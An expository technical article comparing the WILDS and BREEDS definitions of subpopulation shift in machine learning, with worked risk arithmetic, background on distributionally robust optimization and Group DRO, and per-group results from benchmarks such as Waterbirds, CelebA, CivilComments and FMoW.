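# Two definitions of subpopulation shift: known groups in new proportions, and unseen kinds of a known class

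## Groups, mixtures and one term with two meanings

In machine learning, subpopulation shift is a change in the make-up of data between a model's training and its later use. The change concerns recognisable parts of the data, such as regions, hospitals, dog breeds or groups of people. Researchers study it because a model with a high average score can still do badly on a part of the data that was small or missing in training. Later papers cite the definitions in two benchmarks (public collections of data for testing models), WILDS and BREEDS, both from 2020, but the two definitions differ.

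### Distributions, groups and proportions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Developers usually train it by adjusting its parameters to fit labelled examples. The standard training method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. The loss measures how far each answer is from the true label.

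Examples are drawn from a probability distribution, which fixes how likely each pair of input and label is. The training distribution produces the examples for learning, and the test distribution produces those for evaluation or use. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain why ERM makes sense when the two are the same. If examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a given classifier's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on that distribution, meaning that the estimate is right on average over many samples. The argument covers only the distribution that produced the sample. Any difference between the training and test distributions is a distribution shift. Under a shift, a good score on training data, or on held-out data from the same distribution, guarantees nothing about performance on the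 test distribution.

That leaves "any difference" very wide. One way to bring order into it is to divide the data into groups. A group, or subpopulation, is a part of the data marked off by some property. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, call it a domain, and their examples include the hospital that supplied a tissue slide, the region in a satellite image and the demographic group that an online comment mentions. Each group d has its own distribution P_d, and the whole is a mixture of them:

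P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · P_d

The numbers q are the group proportions, or mixture weights. They are nonnegative and sum to one in each line. To sample from a mixture, we pick a group with probability q(d), then pick an example from that group. The same P_d appears in both lines, so only q changes. This assumes, for example, that poodles look the same in the test photographs as they did in training, and real data can violate that assumption.

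The support of a distribution is the set of groups, or of inputs, with a probability above zero.

Take a classifier that tells dogs from cats. Half of the photographs show dogs, in training and in the test, and the cats do not change. The dogs do, in one of two ways:

| Share of the dog photographs | Training | Test, case one | Test, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodles | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Terriers | 5% | 50% | 0% |
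| Dalmatians | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Here "dog" is a superclass, a broad class that the classifier predicts, and each breed is a subtype, a finer kind within it. The classifier never has to name the breed, so the correct label for a Dalmatian is "dog", which is on the list of labels.

Suppose the classifier recognises 98% of poodles and 70% of terriers as dogs. Its accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the groups, so on the training mix of dogs it scores 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6%. In case one it scores 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84%, a drop of 12.6 points, although its parameters are the same and neither breed has become harder to recognise. The drop equals the weight that moved from poodles to terriers (45 points) times the accuracy gap between the breeds (28 points). A move toward poodles would have raised the score. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation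 of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general relation for models of tabular data, in which the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ in risk (expected loss), and whether the weight moves toward or away from the harder groups.

Given the new proportions, anyone with held-out photographs of both breeds could have calculated the 84% in advance. That isn't possible in case two, because the score is the accuracy on Dalmatians and the training mix contains none. The accuracy might be 95% or 40%, and finding out requires pictures of Dalmatians.

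### Two benchmarks, two senses

Published papers use "subpopulation shift" for both cases. Koh and colleagues use it for case one, where "the training and test domains overlap, but their relative proportions differ". They call testing on groups absent from training "domain generalization" and treat it as a separate problem.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses the term to mean case two. Its abstract describes robustness to subpopulation shift as the ability to generalize to "novel data subpopulations that were not observed during training". The Dalmatian example comes from this paper, where the question is whether a model can recognise Dalmatians as dogs when its training dogs were all poodles and terriers. If breeds are treated as domains, what *BREEDS* calls subpopulation shift falls under a different heading in the other benchmark.

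The BREEDS team was aware of the other sense. Their survey of earlier benchmarks describes subpopulation shifts broadly, as differences in how well the data represent each subpopulation. They present their own subject as a "relatively less studied" form, in which some subpopulations are entirely absent from training. In a footnote, they add that their method could also produce milder shifts, where the two distributions overlap and only the frequencies vary. Koh and colleagues list BREEDS among existing datasets and describe it as having disjoint subclasses, but they do not remark on the shared term.

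The broad description could cover both cases, because a proportion can be zero. If the list of groups includes Dalmatians from the start, then case two is also a change of mixture weights, with one weight going from 0 to 1 and two others falling to 0. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, characterises subpopulation shift in this way, by changes in the proportions of subpopulations. Among the forms it lists is the case in which an attribute (a property of the input other than its label, such as the background of a photograph) has no training data at all, for which it cites BREEDS. The notation is sound, but the term then covers both a group about which the training data hold a little information and a group about which they hold none directly. The dog example showed that these two cases behave differently when someone tries to predict a score.

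Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explicitly note the term's two meanings in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, an ICLR 2023 paper on failure detection, the task of using a confidence score to catch a classifier's wrong answers. In Appendix A, they sort the sources of wrong answers into three kinds: ordinary inputs from the training distribution, inputs that have changed but still belong to a known category, and inputs that belong to no known category. They place subpopulation shift in the second kind, using the term in the BREEDS sense, for unseen variations of the training categories such as new breeds of a known animal. In footnote 6, they warn that WILDS uses the term differently, for "variations of category *frequencies* as opposed to unseen variations".

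The footnote is right about the difference, but its word "category" could be misread as a class that the model predicts. In WILDS, the domain changes in frequency, and a domain need not be such a class. Kimura and Hino use "target shift" for a change in how common the classes themselves are, say from half dogs to four-fifths dogs, with the pictures of each class otherwise the same. In case one, the share of dogs stays at one half, and only the composition of the dogs changes.

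Jaeger and colleagues merge subpopulation shift in their sense with domain shift (a new clinic, a different scanner) and call the result sub-class shift, without trying to settle the usage. Their sub-class shift experiments use two WILDS datasets, one of tissue slides from several hospitals and one of photographs from wildlife cameras. They also use a BREEDS task and a version of the image collection CIFAR-100 in which they hold out one class from each superclass during training. Koh and colleagues classify both WILDS datasets as domain generalization. None of the four therefore isolates a change in proportions, and a reader who knew "subpopulation shift" only from WILDS could easily mistake the sub-class results for evidence about case one.

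### The double usage in recent work

More than five years after the two benchmarks, researchers have not settled on one definition. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (November 2026), Pan, Wang and colleagues define subpopulation shift as a change in subgroup proportions between training and test, and cite WILDS. They ask whether a training set needs equal shares of every group, and test this by varying the training proportions and evaluating on balanced test data, which with four groups means 25% each. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies the same definition to models that predict the time until an event. Its simulation mixes two hidden groups at 95% and 5% in 3,000 training examples, and at 80% and 20% in 5,000 test examples. *ProME* (2026), on learning without group labels, also describes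 proportions that change while the distribution inside each group may stay fixed.

Other work from the same year keeps the BREEDS sense. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled test data. Their test sets for subpopulation shift come from four BREEDS datasets, whose training and test halves contain different subclasses of the same superclass. This usage dates back to at least 2021, when *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* described the term as involving no overlap between training and test subpopulations.

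Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, also study unseen kinds of known classes, but prefer the term "subtype robustness". They ask whether a classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy on such inputs. In their review of related work, they call the wider benchmarks for subpopulation and domain shift an umbrella and note that "the underlying shift definitions differ". They describe their own setting as an extreme case because the subtypes are absent from training, not just rare.

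A single paper sometimes uses both senses. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) introduces subpopulation shift through misleading attributes. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. The data contain very few blond men, so a model learns to treat "man" as a sign of "not blond". The groups are combinations of attribute and label, all of them have training examples, and the measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any listed group. An appendix adds two BREEDS tasks as "subpopulation shift benchmarks". For these, the paper compares accuracy on the training kinds with accuracy on the new kinds instead of using worst-group accuracy. The measure changes because the problem is different, but the paper uses the same term for both problems.

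Surveys give a newcomer little help with the definition. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, also illustrate the term with dogs and cats. Labradors and beagles are most prevalent in their training data, and Chihuahuas and pit bulls are more common in the test data. "More common" suggests known groups in new proportions, yet they recommend testing on BREEDS, where the training and test sets have no breeds in common.

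Kimura and Hino cite BREEDS and *Change is Hard*, and describe subpopulation shift in prose as a change in the data distribution within a particular subgroup between training and testing. This is a third idea, because the mixture equations above hold the distribution within each group fixed. Their formal definition divides the support of the training inputs into parts S_1 to S_m and that of the test inputs into parts T_1 to T_m. Parts with different numbers must not overlap, while S_i and T_i may coincide, overlap or be disjoint. A subpopulation shift occurs if, for at least one i, the probability of S_i in training differs from the probability of T_i in the test.

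The definition gives two answers for the Dalmatians, depending on what the parts are. If the parts are the classes, S_1 contains the poodles and terriers, T_1 contains the Dalmatians, and the cats form the second pair. Dogs make up half of the photographs in both sets, so no probability differs and there is no subpopulation shift, even though BREEDS uses this example to explain the term. If the parts are the breeds, with an empty part wherever a breed is missing, the Dalmatians go from zero to half of all photographs, which counts as a shift. The supports in the formula allow for unseen kinds, but the condition only compares probabilities. The remedy the survey reports next fits that condition. It weights each example inversely to the frequency of its subpopulation, which can make the few terriers in training count for more, but there are no Dalmatians in training to weight.

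Separate names avoid the confusion. *Frequency shift* is the WILDS sense, in which every group in the test data also occurs in training but the group proportions differ. *Unseen-subtype shift* is the BREEDS sense, in which the classes stay the same but the test examples come from kinds of those classes that were absent from training. Neither name is standard, though Su and colleagues use a phrase close to the second in their subtitle. Case one is a frequency shift and case two is an unseen-subtype shift. Real test data can combine them, as in a test set whose dogs are 45% poodles, 45% terriers and 10% Dalmatians. No one could tell from a single accuracy figure for that set how much of a drop came from the terriers and how much from the Dalmatians.

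## The first definition: known groups in new proportions

Koh and colleagues define subpopulation shift and domain generalization in the same notation and distinguish them by comparing two sets. Much of the theory of frequency shift then follows in a line or two of algebra, assuming that the distribution within each group stays the same before and after the shift.

### The WILDS definitions

Number the groups from 1 to D. Each example is a triple (x, y, d), where x is the input, y the correct label and d the number of the group that the example comes from. As before, each group has a fixed distribution P_d, here over such triples, and the training and test distributions mix these with weights q_train(d) and q_test(d). Two sets record which groups have any weight at all:

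D_train = {d : q_train(d) > 0}

D_test = {d : q_test(d) > 0}

Koh and colleagues define subpopulation shift as the case where the groups in the test data (D_test) are a subset of those in the training data (D_train) and their proportions differ. In domain generalization, D_train and D_test have no group in common. The test data can leave out some training groups, so testing a model on terriers alone is still a subpopulation shift if the model was trained on poodles and terriers.

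Some cases strictly fit neither definition. In the dog example, suppose the cats are a group of their own. In case two, D_train then contains poodles, terriers and cats, while D_test contains Dalmatians and cats. The sets share the cats, so they aren't disjoint, and D_test isn't a subset of D_train because it includes Dalmatians. Domain generalization does fit the dogs taken alone. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some problems are hard to classify, and mention a test domain that occurs in training at a very low frequency. That strictly counts as subpopulation shift, however few the examples. Several of their datasets combine both kinds of shift by design, such as satellite images from known regions but later years.

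During training, the algorithm is given the group number of every example. At test time, the classifier receives either x alone or both x and d, depending on the application. Koh and colleagues typically try to minimize the average error on the test distribution in domain generalization, and the largest error on any test domain in subpopulation shift. Neither target is part of the definition, and an average over equally weighted groups is also a valid score under a frequency shift.

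The mixture equations are less useful in domain generalization, because they don't limit how much an unseen test group may differ from the training groups. Koh and colleagues informally add that limit by noting that the test domains typically resemble the training domains, which makes the problem tractable.

### How new proportions change the error rate

Take a classifier that has finished training, and let R_d be its risk on group d, meaning its expected loss on examples from P_d. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R_d is the error rate on the group. Both mixtures use the same P_d, so both use the same R_d. The overall risk is Σ_d q_train(d) · R_d in training and Σ_d q_test(d) · R_d in the test, and subtraction gives

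R_test − R_train = Σ_d (q_test(d) − q_train(d)) · R_d

Suppose the classifier misclassifies 4% of a large group and 40% of a small one, and the groups make up 95% and 5% of the training data.

| Test proportions (large / small group) | Error rate | Change from training | Weight that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 4.0% | −1.8 points | 5% |
| 95 / 5 (as in training) | 5.8% | 0 | 0% |
| 80 / 20 | 11.2% | +5.4 points | 15% |
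| 50 / 50 | 22.0% | +16.2 points | 45% |
| 0 / 100 | 40.0% | +34.2 points | 95% |

The last column is the total variation distance between the two sets of proportions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In every row, the size of the change is this distance times 36 points, the gap between the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* proves the version for any number of groups:

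R_test − R_train = TV(q_test, q_train) · (R_max − R_min) · A

Here TV is the total variation distance, R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest group risks, and A is a number between −1 and 1.

The proof starts from the fact that both sets of proportions sum to one, so the groups that gain weight gain exactly as much as the others lose. That amount is the total variation distance. The change in risk is therefore this distance times the difference between the average risk of the groups that gained and the average risk of the groups that lost, with each group counted in proportion to its gain or loss. Both averages lie between R_min and R_max, so they cannot differ by more than R_max − R_min. A is their difference divided by that range, and its sign shows whether the weight moved toward riskier groups or away from them.

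The risk can therefore change by at most the total variation distance times the range of group risks. With two groups, the change always equals this limit, but with more groups the limit can be far larger than the actual change. If a third group has a 12% error rate and 15 points of weight move to it from the 4% group, the error rises by 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 points, while the limit is 0.15 × 36 = 5.4 points.

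The formula describes a fixed classifier. If a developer changes the training proportions and trains again, the values of R_d also change, and so can the gap between the groups. The tabular paper analyses this with two groups and a shortcut, a feature that always matches the label in the larger group and always contradicts it in the smaller one. If ρ is the share of the larger group and the labels are balanced within each group, the correlation between shortcut and label in the training data is 2ρ − 1, or 0.9 at a 95/5 split. For classifiers that minimize average risk, the paper proves that the small group's risk minus the large group's risk never falls as ρ rises. Its simulations use TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on four groups that are equally common in the test data. When the two majority groups supplied 90% of the training data, average accuracy over the groups was about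 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

### Where the definition came from

Each row of the table depends on knowing the test proportions. The frequency definition comes largely from work on cases where they are unknown. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), researchers choose a set of test distributions that might occur, then train the model to do as well as possible on the worst one. The result depends heavily on which set they choose.

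Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that preparing for too broad a set of distributions can defeat the purpose. A standard choice was to include every distribution within some divergence, a measure of difference, from the training distribution. An adversary can then add weight to any individual example. If performance is measured by error rate, the adversary adds weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case error depends only on how much of the data they make up. Hu and colleagues proved that, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%, it ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error on the training distribution. Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error therefore means choosing the one that fits the training distribution best.

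Their solution was to tie the weights together. They gave each example a category z and assumed

p(x, y | z) = q(x, y | z), while q(z) ≠ p(z)

where p is the training distribution and q the test distribution. With d in place of z, this is the mixture model that WILDS later used. Hu and colleagues credit the assumption to Storkey and Sugiyama, who published it in 2007. They leave the grouping to the user, who might go by class, by a finer category such as influenza types A, B and C, or by the time and place of collection.

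They also limit how far the proportions can move. One version requires the average squared deviation of the weights q(z)/p(z) from 1 to stay below a number δ. For small enough δ, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus √δ times the standard deviation of the risk across groups. That standard deviation is 7.8 points in the example with 4% and 40% errors. At δ = 0.5, the value used in the paper's experiments, the worst-case error is 5.8 + 0.71 × 7.8, or about 11.3%, which corresponds to a test mix close to 80/20.

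The name "subpopulation shift" appears, with much the same meaning, in Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained a language model on restaurant and other reviews from the website Yelp and measured its perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text, on such reviews. It was 32. When they trained on a mixture of 10% Yelp and 90% newswire text, the perplexity rose to 43, because ordinary training favours the common material. They wanted a single model that would do well on any test distribution that is a subpopulation of the training distribution, and gave that phrase an exact meaning. For some fixed α above zero, every topic z must satisfy

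α · p_test(z) ≤ p_train(z)

In other words, a fraction α of the training distribution already has the test proportions. In the two-group example, an 80/20 test satisfies the condition with α = 0.25, because all of the small group (5% of the data) and part of the large group (20% of the data) together form a quarter of the training distribution with an 80/20 mix. The 50/50 test needs α = 0.1. If a test group has no training data, no positive α works. So with finitely many groups, some positive α works exactly when D_test is a subset of D_train, and the WILDS definition amounts to the condition of Oren and colleagues without a lower limit on α.

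Like Hu's team, Oren and colleagues had to limit the adversary's freedom. If the adversary can choose individual sentences, it chooses the oddest ones, including ungrammatical ones that no one wants a model to imitate. They therefore let only the topic proportions vary and kept the distribution of sentences within each topic constant. An algorithm assigned the topics from the words in each sentence, without human labels.

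They also found that some topics are harder than others for any model to predict. Worst-case training focused almost entirely on long news stories, where little improvement was possible. To correct for this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Koh and colleagues give a similar warning about interpreting test scores. Wheat heads are harder to detect where the plants grow densely, so a model could score poorly in such a region even if all its training images came from there. Likewise, the 40% error rate in the example could reflect scarce training data or a hard group, and the arithmetic in the table would be the same either way.

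Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, removed the limit on the proportions and allowed any mixture of the training groups. They used prior knowledge of misleading correlations to define the groups, with one for each combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds photographed over land. WILDS uses the resulting training method, Group DRO, as its baseline for subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues trace Group DRO to a 2015 statistical method by Meinshausen and Bühlmann. Part of the continuity comes from shared authors, since Weihua Hu, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang all co-wrote WILDS.

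### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Admitting every mixture sounds like a demand to check infinitely many test distributions. In fact it is enough to check each group once. For a fixed classifier and any proportions q,

Σ_d q(d) · R_d ≤ Σ_d q(d) · R_max = R_max

The first step replaces each group's risk with the highest one, and the second uses the fact that the proportions sum to one. Putting all the weight on a group whose risk is R_max turns the inequality into an equality, so the worst risk over all mixtures equals the risk of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument using linear programming. The optimum of a linear program lies at a corner of the set of allowed values, and each corner of the set of mixtures is a single group.

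The equality holds for every classifier separately. A search for the classifier with the lowest risk under the worst proportions is therefore the same problem as a search for the classifier with the lowest worst-group risk:

min over classifiers of max over q of Σ_d q(d) · R_d = min over classifiers of max over d of R_d

For error rates, the corresponding score is worst-group accuracy, which is 60% in the running example. Accuracy on any test mixture of the two groups is at least that high. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind the GAP* that worst-group accuracy is the natural goal because the developer does not know the test weights at training time.

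A better worst-group guarantee can mean more errors overall when the actual proportions are mild. An alternative classifier that errs on 15% of both groups has a worst-group accuracy of 85%, compared with 60% for the running classifier. Yet at 80/20 its overall error is 15%, compared with 11.2% for the running classifier. The alternative has the lower overall error only when the large group's share falls below (40 − 15) / (40 − 4), or about 69%. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove this threshold for the general case of two groups, comparing ordinary training with training that forces the two risks to be equal. Someone with good reason to expect a test mix near 80/20 might sensibly prefer the running classifier, unless errors in the small group are especially harmful.

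Despite the equivalence, training on the worst group alone can fail, because the worst group can change as the classifier changes, and concentrating on one group may ruin performance on another. There is also not always a fixed set of weights that gives the same result as minimizing the worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters and the sets involved are well behaved. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, they construct a counterexample with two data points. The best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, while any weighting of the two points leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

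### Reweighting toward known proportions

If the test proportions are known, there is no need to plan for the worst. The test risk can be rewritten as a weighted training risk:

R_test = Σ_d q_test(d) · R_d = Σ_d q_train(d) · w(d) · R_d, where w(d) = q_test(d) / q_train(d)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each example's loss counts w(d) times. We can therefore estimate the risk under the new proportions using labelled examples from the training distribution, without collecting any test examples. The division requires q_train(d) to be above zero wherever q_test(d) is, which is the WILDS condition that D_test be a subset of D_train. For the Dalmatians, q_train(d) is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

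If 1,000 held-out examples are split 95/5 between a large and a small group, and the test is split 80/20, each of the 950 examples from the large group counts about 0.84 times and each of the 50 from the small group counts 4 times. The weighted totals are 800 and 200. The largest weight, 4, is the reciprocal of 0.25, the value of α for the same test under Oren and colleagues' definition.

Weights correct the proportions but add no information about the small group. If that group has 50 examples and a true error rate of 40%, the estimate of its error rate has a standard error of about 7 points. At 95/5, this uncertainty hardly affects the overall figure, because the group contributes only a twentieth of it. At 50/50, the group contributes half, and the small sample adds about 3.5 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate. The same weights can go into the training loss, although Sagawa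 and colleagues point out that they have little effect once a network fits every training example perfectly.

### The premise that groups stay the same inside

The formulas above use the same R_d for training and test. This is valid if each P_d is the same in both, but a weaker condition is enough. Maity and colleagues assume only that, for every model in the class under study, the expected loss on each group is the same in training and test. They call the list of a model's group risks its risk profile, and the overall risk is the sum of the entries weighted by the group proportions. Two distributions can differ in many ways and still give the same risk profile.

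They call their assumption slightly less restrictive than the usual one. How much less restrictive it is depends on the class of models, because each additional model adds another equality that must hold. They need the condition for the whole class because they study which model training will select. To predict the score of one finished classifier, equality for that classifier is enough. The weaker assumption also supports weaker conclusions. For example, a filter for toxic comments could keep a 40% error rate on some group while its mistakes change from flagging harmless comments to missing toxic ones. The risk formula would still give the correct error rate but would not show this change.

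Biased data collection can violate even the weaker premise. In an example from Maity and colleagues, the collection process discards some of the positive cases from a disadvantaged group. The proportion of positive cases in that group then differs between training and test, though the distributions within the positives and within the negatives stay the same.

Accuracy on a small group can be lower on test images than on training images even if P_d is exactly the same in both sets, because a network can memorize a few dozen training pictures. In one of the Waterbirds models that Sagawa and colleagues trained, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The R_d in the formulas should therefore be estimated from held-out examples.

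Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when the distribution inside a group changes. They altered only the minority group in standard datasets and kept the list of groups the same. In CelebA the minority group is blond men, about 1% of the data. They limited this group to men without glasses in the training set and men with glasses in the test set. The worst-group accuracy of a Group DRO model was 89.3% on the original split and 59.8% on the altered one. Average accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, was nearly the same on both, at 92.6% and 92.4%.

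The effect was smaller elsewhere. Rotating the test images of one group of coloured digits by 90 degrees reduced the figure from 73.1% to 65.9%. Replacing waterfowl with seabirds among the waterbirds over land appeared to raise the figure from 90.6% to 91.7%, but the original dataset mislabels some species. With correct labels, the figure before the replacement was 94.1%, so the replacement lowered it by 2.4 points. Because each experiment also changes the test images, some of the loss may come from harder images. Still, the CelebA result is large enough to show that a floor for every mixture of P_1 to P_D is no longer guaranteed once a P_d changes. Jo and colleagues therefore train against a wider set of test distributions, in which the proportions can take any value and each group's distribution can also move a limited distance. This gave 72.1% on the altered CelebA split.

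In the CelebA experiment, both datasets contain a group called "blond men", so a comparison of group names would suggest that only the proportions can differ. Inside that group, however, the test consists of a kind of portrait that was absent from training. Labelled test data make it possible to separate the two effects. If R′_d is the risk that the classifier actually has on group d in the test, then

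R_test − R_train = Σ_d (q_test(d) − q_train(d)) · R_d + Σ_d q_test(d) · (R′_d − R_d)

The first sum is the effect of the new proportions, and the second is the effect of changes inside the groups. Suppose the classifier with error rates of 4% and 40% gets 15% wrong on a test set with an 80/20 split. The new proportions account for the rise from 5.8% to 11.2%, and changes inside the groups account for the remaining 3.8 points. If the large group's error rate is still 4%, the small group's must have risen from 40% to 59%.

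## Benchmarks that change group proportions

A benchmark can test for frequency shift even when nobody knows what the group proportions will be where a classifier is used. Its designers choose the groups, leave some rare in the training data, score the trained classifier on each group separately and report the lowest score. The classifier's score on any mixture of these groups is at least as high as the lowest one, so the test set doesn't have to match the proportions of any particular place of use.

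### Groups built from a label and an attribute

Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to test Group DRO, closely follows this design. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) explains that the images combine birds from one collection with backgrounds from another, and that each group is a combination of bird type and background. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird over land.

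One fixed model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classifies 97.3% of landbirds over land but only 56.5% of waterbirds over land. With groups weighted by their training proportions, classifying every waterbird over land correctly would raise overall accuracy by just half a point, so the failure would have little effect on that average.

Sagawa and colleagues removed the skew from the evaluation images. According to *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), label and background are close to independent in those images. CelebA, the portrait collection with the blond-hair task, keeps its skew in the test set. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training portraits and 180 among 19,962 test portraits, about 0.9% of each set.

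Either design can measure accuracy on each group, because a classifier's accuracy on blond men does not depend on how many other portraits the test set contains. Balancing the test set adds examples of the rare groups, which makes their scores more precise. It also makes the plain average hard to interpret, since hardly anyone expects a population in which half of all waterbirds are over land.

For text, Sagawa and colleagues used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word, because negation is more common in contradictions. Three labels and two attribute values give six groups. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present.

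A model may not rely on a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten surface patterns that correlate with a label in MultiNLI. They used a language model to remove the patterns from sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the two sentences, and measured how much a classifier's predictions changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern affected neither model, despite having an odds ratio of 10. Groups based on that pattern would have revealed no failure caused by it, no matter how skewed the training data was.

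### CivilComments, the one pure case in WILDS

Koh and colleagues classify five of the ten WILDS datasets as domain generalization, four as hybrids of domain generalization and subpopulation shift, and only CivilComments as pure subpopulation shift. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic comments on online articles. Crowdworkers recorded which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims.

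The division by label matters because accuracy per identity alone could hide opposite patterns of error. One of the Group DRO models in the paper correctly classified 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 69.2% of toxic ones. For comments that mention Black people, the figures were 72.2% and 79.6%, so the model flagged harmless comments far more often than it did for Christians.

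The groups overlap, and some comments belong to none. For example, the non-toxic comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" belongs to two groups, one for each identity. The test set has 133,782 comments, while the sizes of its 16 groups add up to 71,854. Because that sum counts some comments more than once, at least 61,928 comments (46%) belong to no group.

This departs from the mixture model, in which every example belongs to exactly one group. The average accuracy on CivilComments is not a weighted average of the 16 group accuracies, and accuracy on comments that mention none of the identities can be lower than the lowest group accuracy. Assigning each comment to exactly one group would require 512 groups, one for each combination of label and identities. Koh and colleagues trained a Group DRO model on those 512 groups and got results similar to those of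 their other Group DRO models, but they consider the intersections of identities too small to score reliably.

They also divided the articles at random among the training, validation and test sets, so the groups have similar proportions in all three. The shift arises only in the scoring, which treats each group as a separate test distribution. The WILDS software package supplies only one labelled test set for CivilComments, but two for each of the three hybrids described below (FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon), one of them in-distribution.

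Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the 269,038 training comments. Ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model generally did worse on them. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Group DRO, with groups defined by label and by whether a comment mentions Black people, reached 70.0%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without demographic information.

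Some of the remaining gap may come from noisier labels rather than group proportions, because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities. Training a separate model on each group could help test this, but comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data, which is too few to train a good model.

### FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon as hybrids

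The task in FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is to classify the use of a building or a piece of land in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so time is an unseen-domain split. Region is a frequency split because Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania all occur in both sets, with far fewer images from Africa and Oceania.

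Koh and colleagues use this dataset to illustrate subpopulation shift at the start of their paper, with an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Their detailed results and their slides, *WILDS ICML*, give 55.7% and 32.3%. It would be natural to blame the shortage of African training images, but the scores on held-out images from the training years contradict that:

| Region | Accuracy, training years | Accuracy, 2016 and later |
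|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Africa was among the regions with the highest accuracy on images from the training years, but not on later images. Oceania, which also has few training images, had the highest accuracy in both periods. If the images within each region had stayed equally hard, a change in the regions' proportions could not have lowered overall accuracy below 58.4%, the lowest regional accuracy for the training years. Overall accuracy on the later images was 53.0%, so changes within the regions account for at least 5.4 of the 6.7 points lost.

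Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period than other regions. African images also show a different mix of categories, with fewer recreational facilities and more single-unit housing. In a further experiment, the team kept the training set the same size but took half of the images from 2013 to 2018. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

In PovertyMap, a model predicts an index of household wealth from satellite images of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. The test countries are absent from the training data, but both sets include urban and rural places. The benchmark computes the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately for urban and rural places and reports the lower of the two.

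Unlike overall accuracy, an overall correlation is not a weighted average of the group scores, so the arithmetic for frequency shift doesn't apply to it. In the unseen countries, the correlation was 0.78 overall, but only 0.59 for urban places and 0.46 for rural ones. The overall figure can exceed both because towns are richer than the countryside, so a model gains a good deal just by telling them apart. The lower of the two group correlations fell from 0.57 in the training countries to 0.45 in the unseen ones, while the overall correlation only fell from 0.82 to 0.78.

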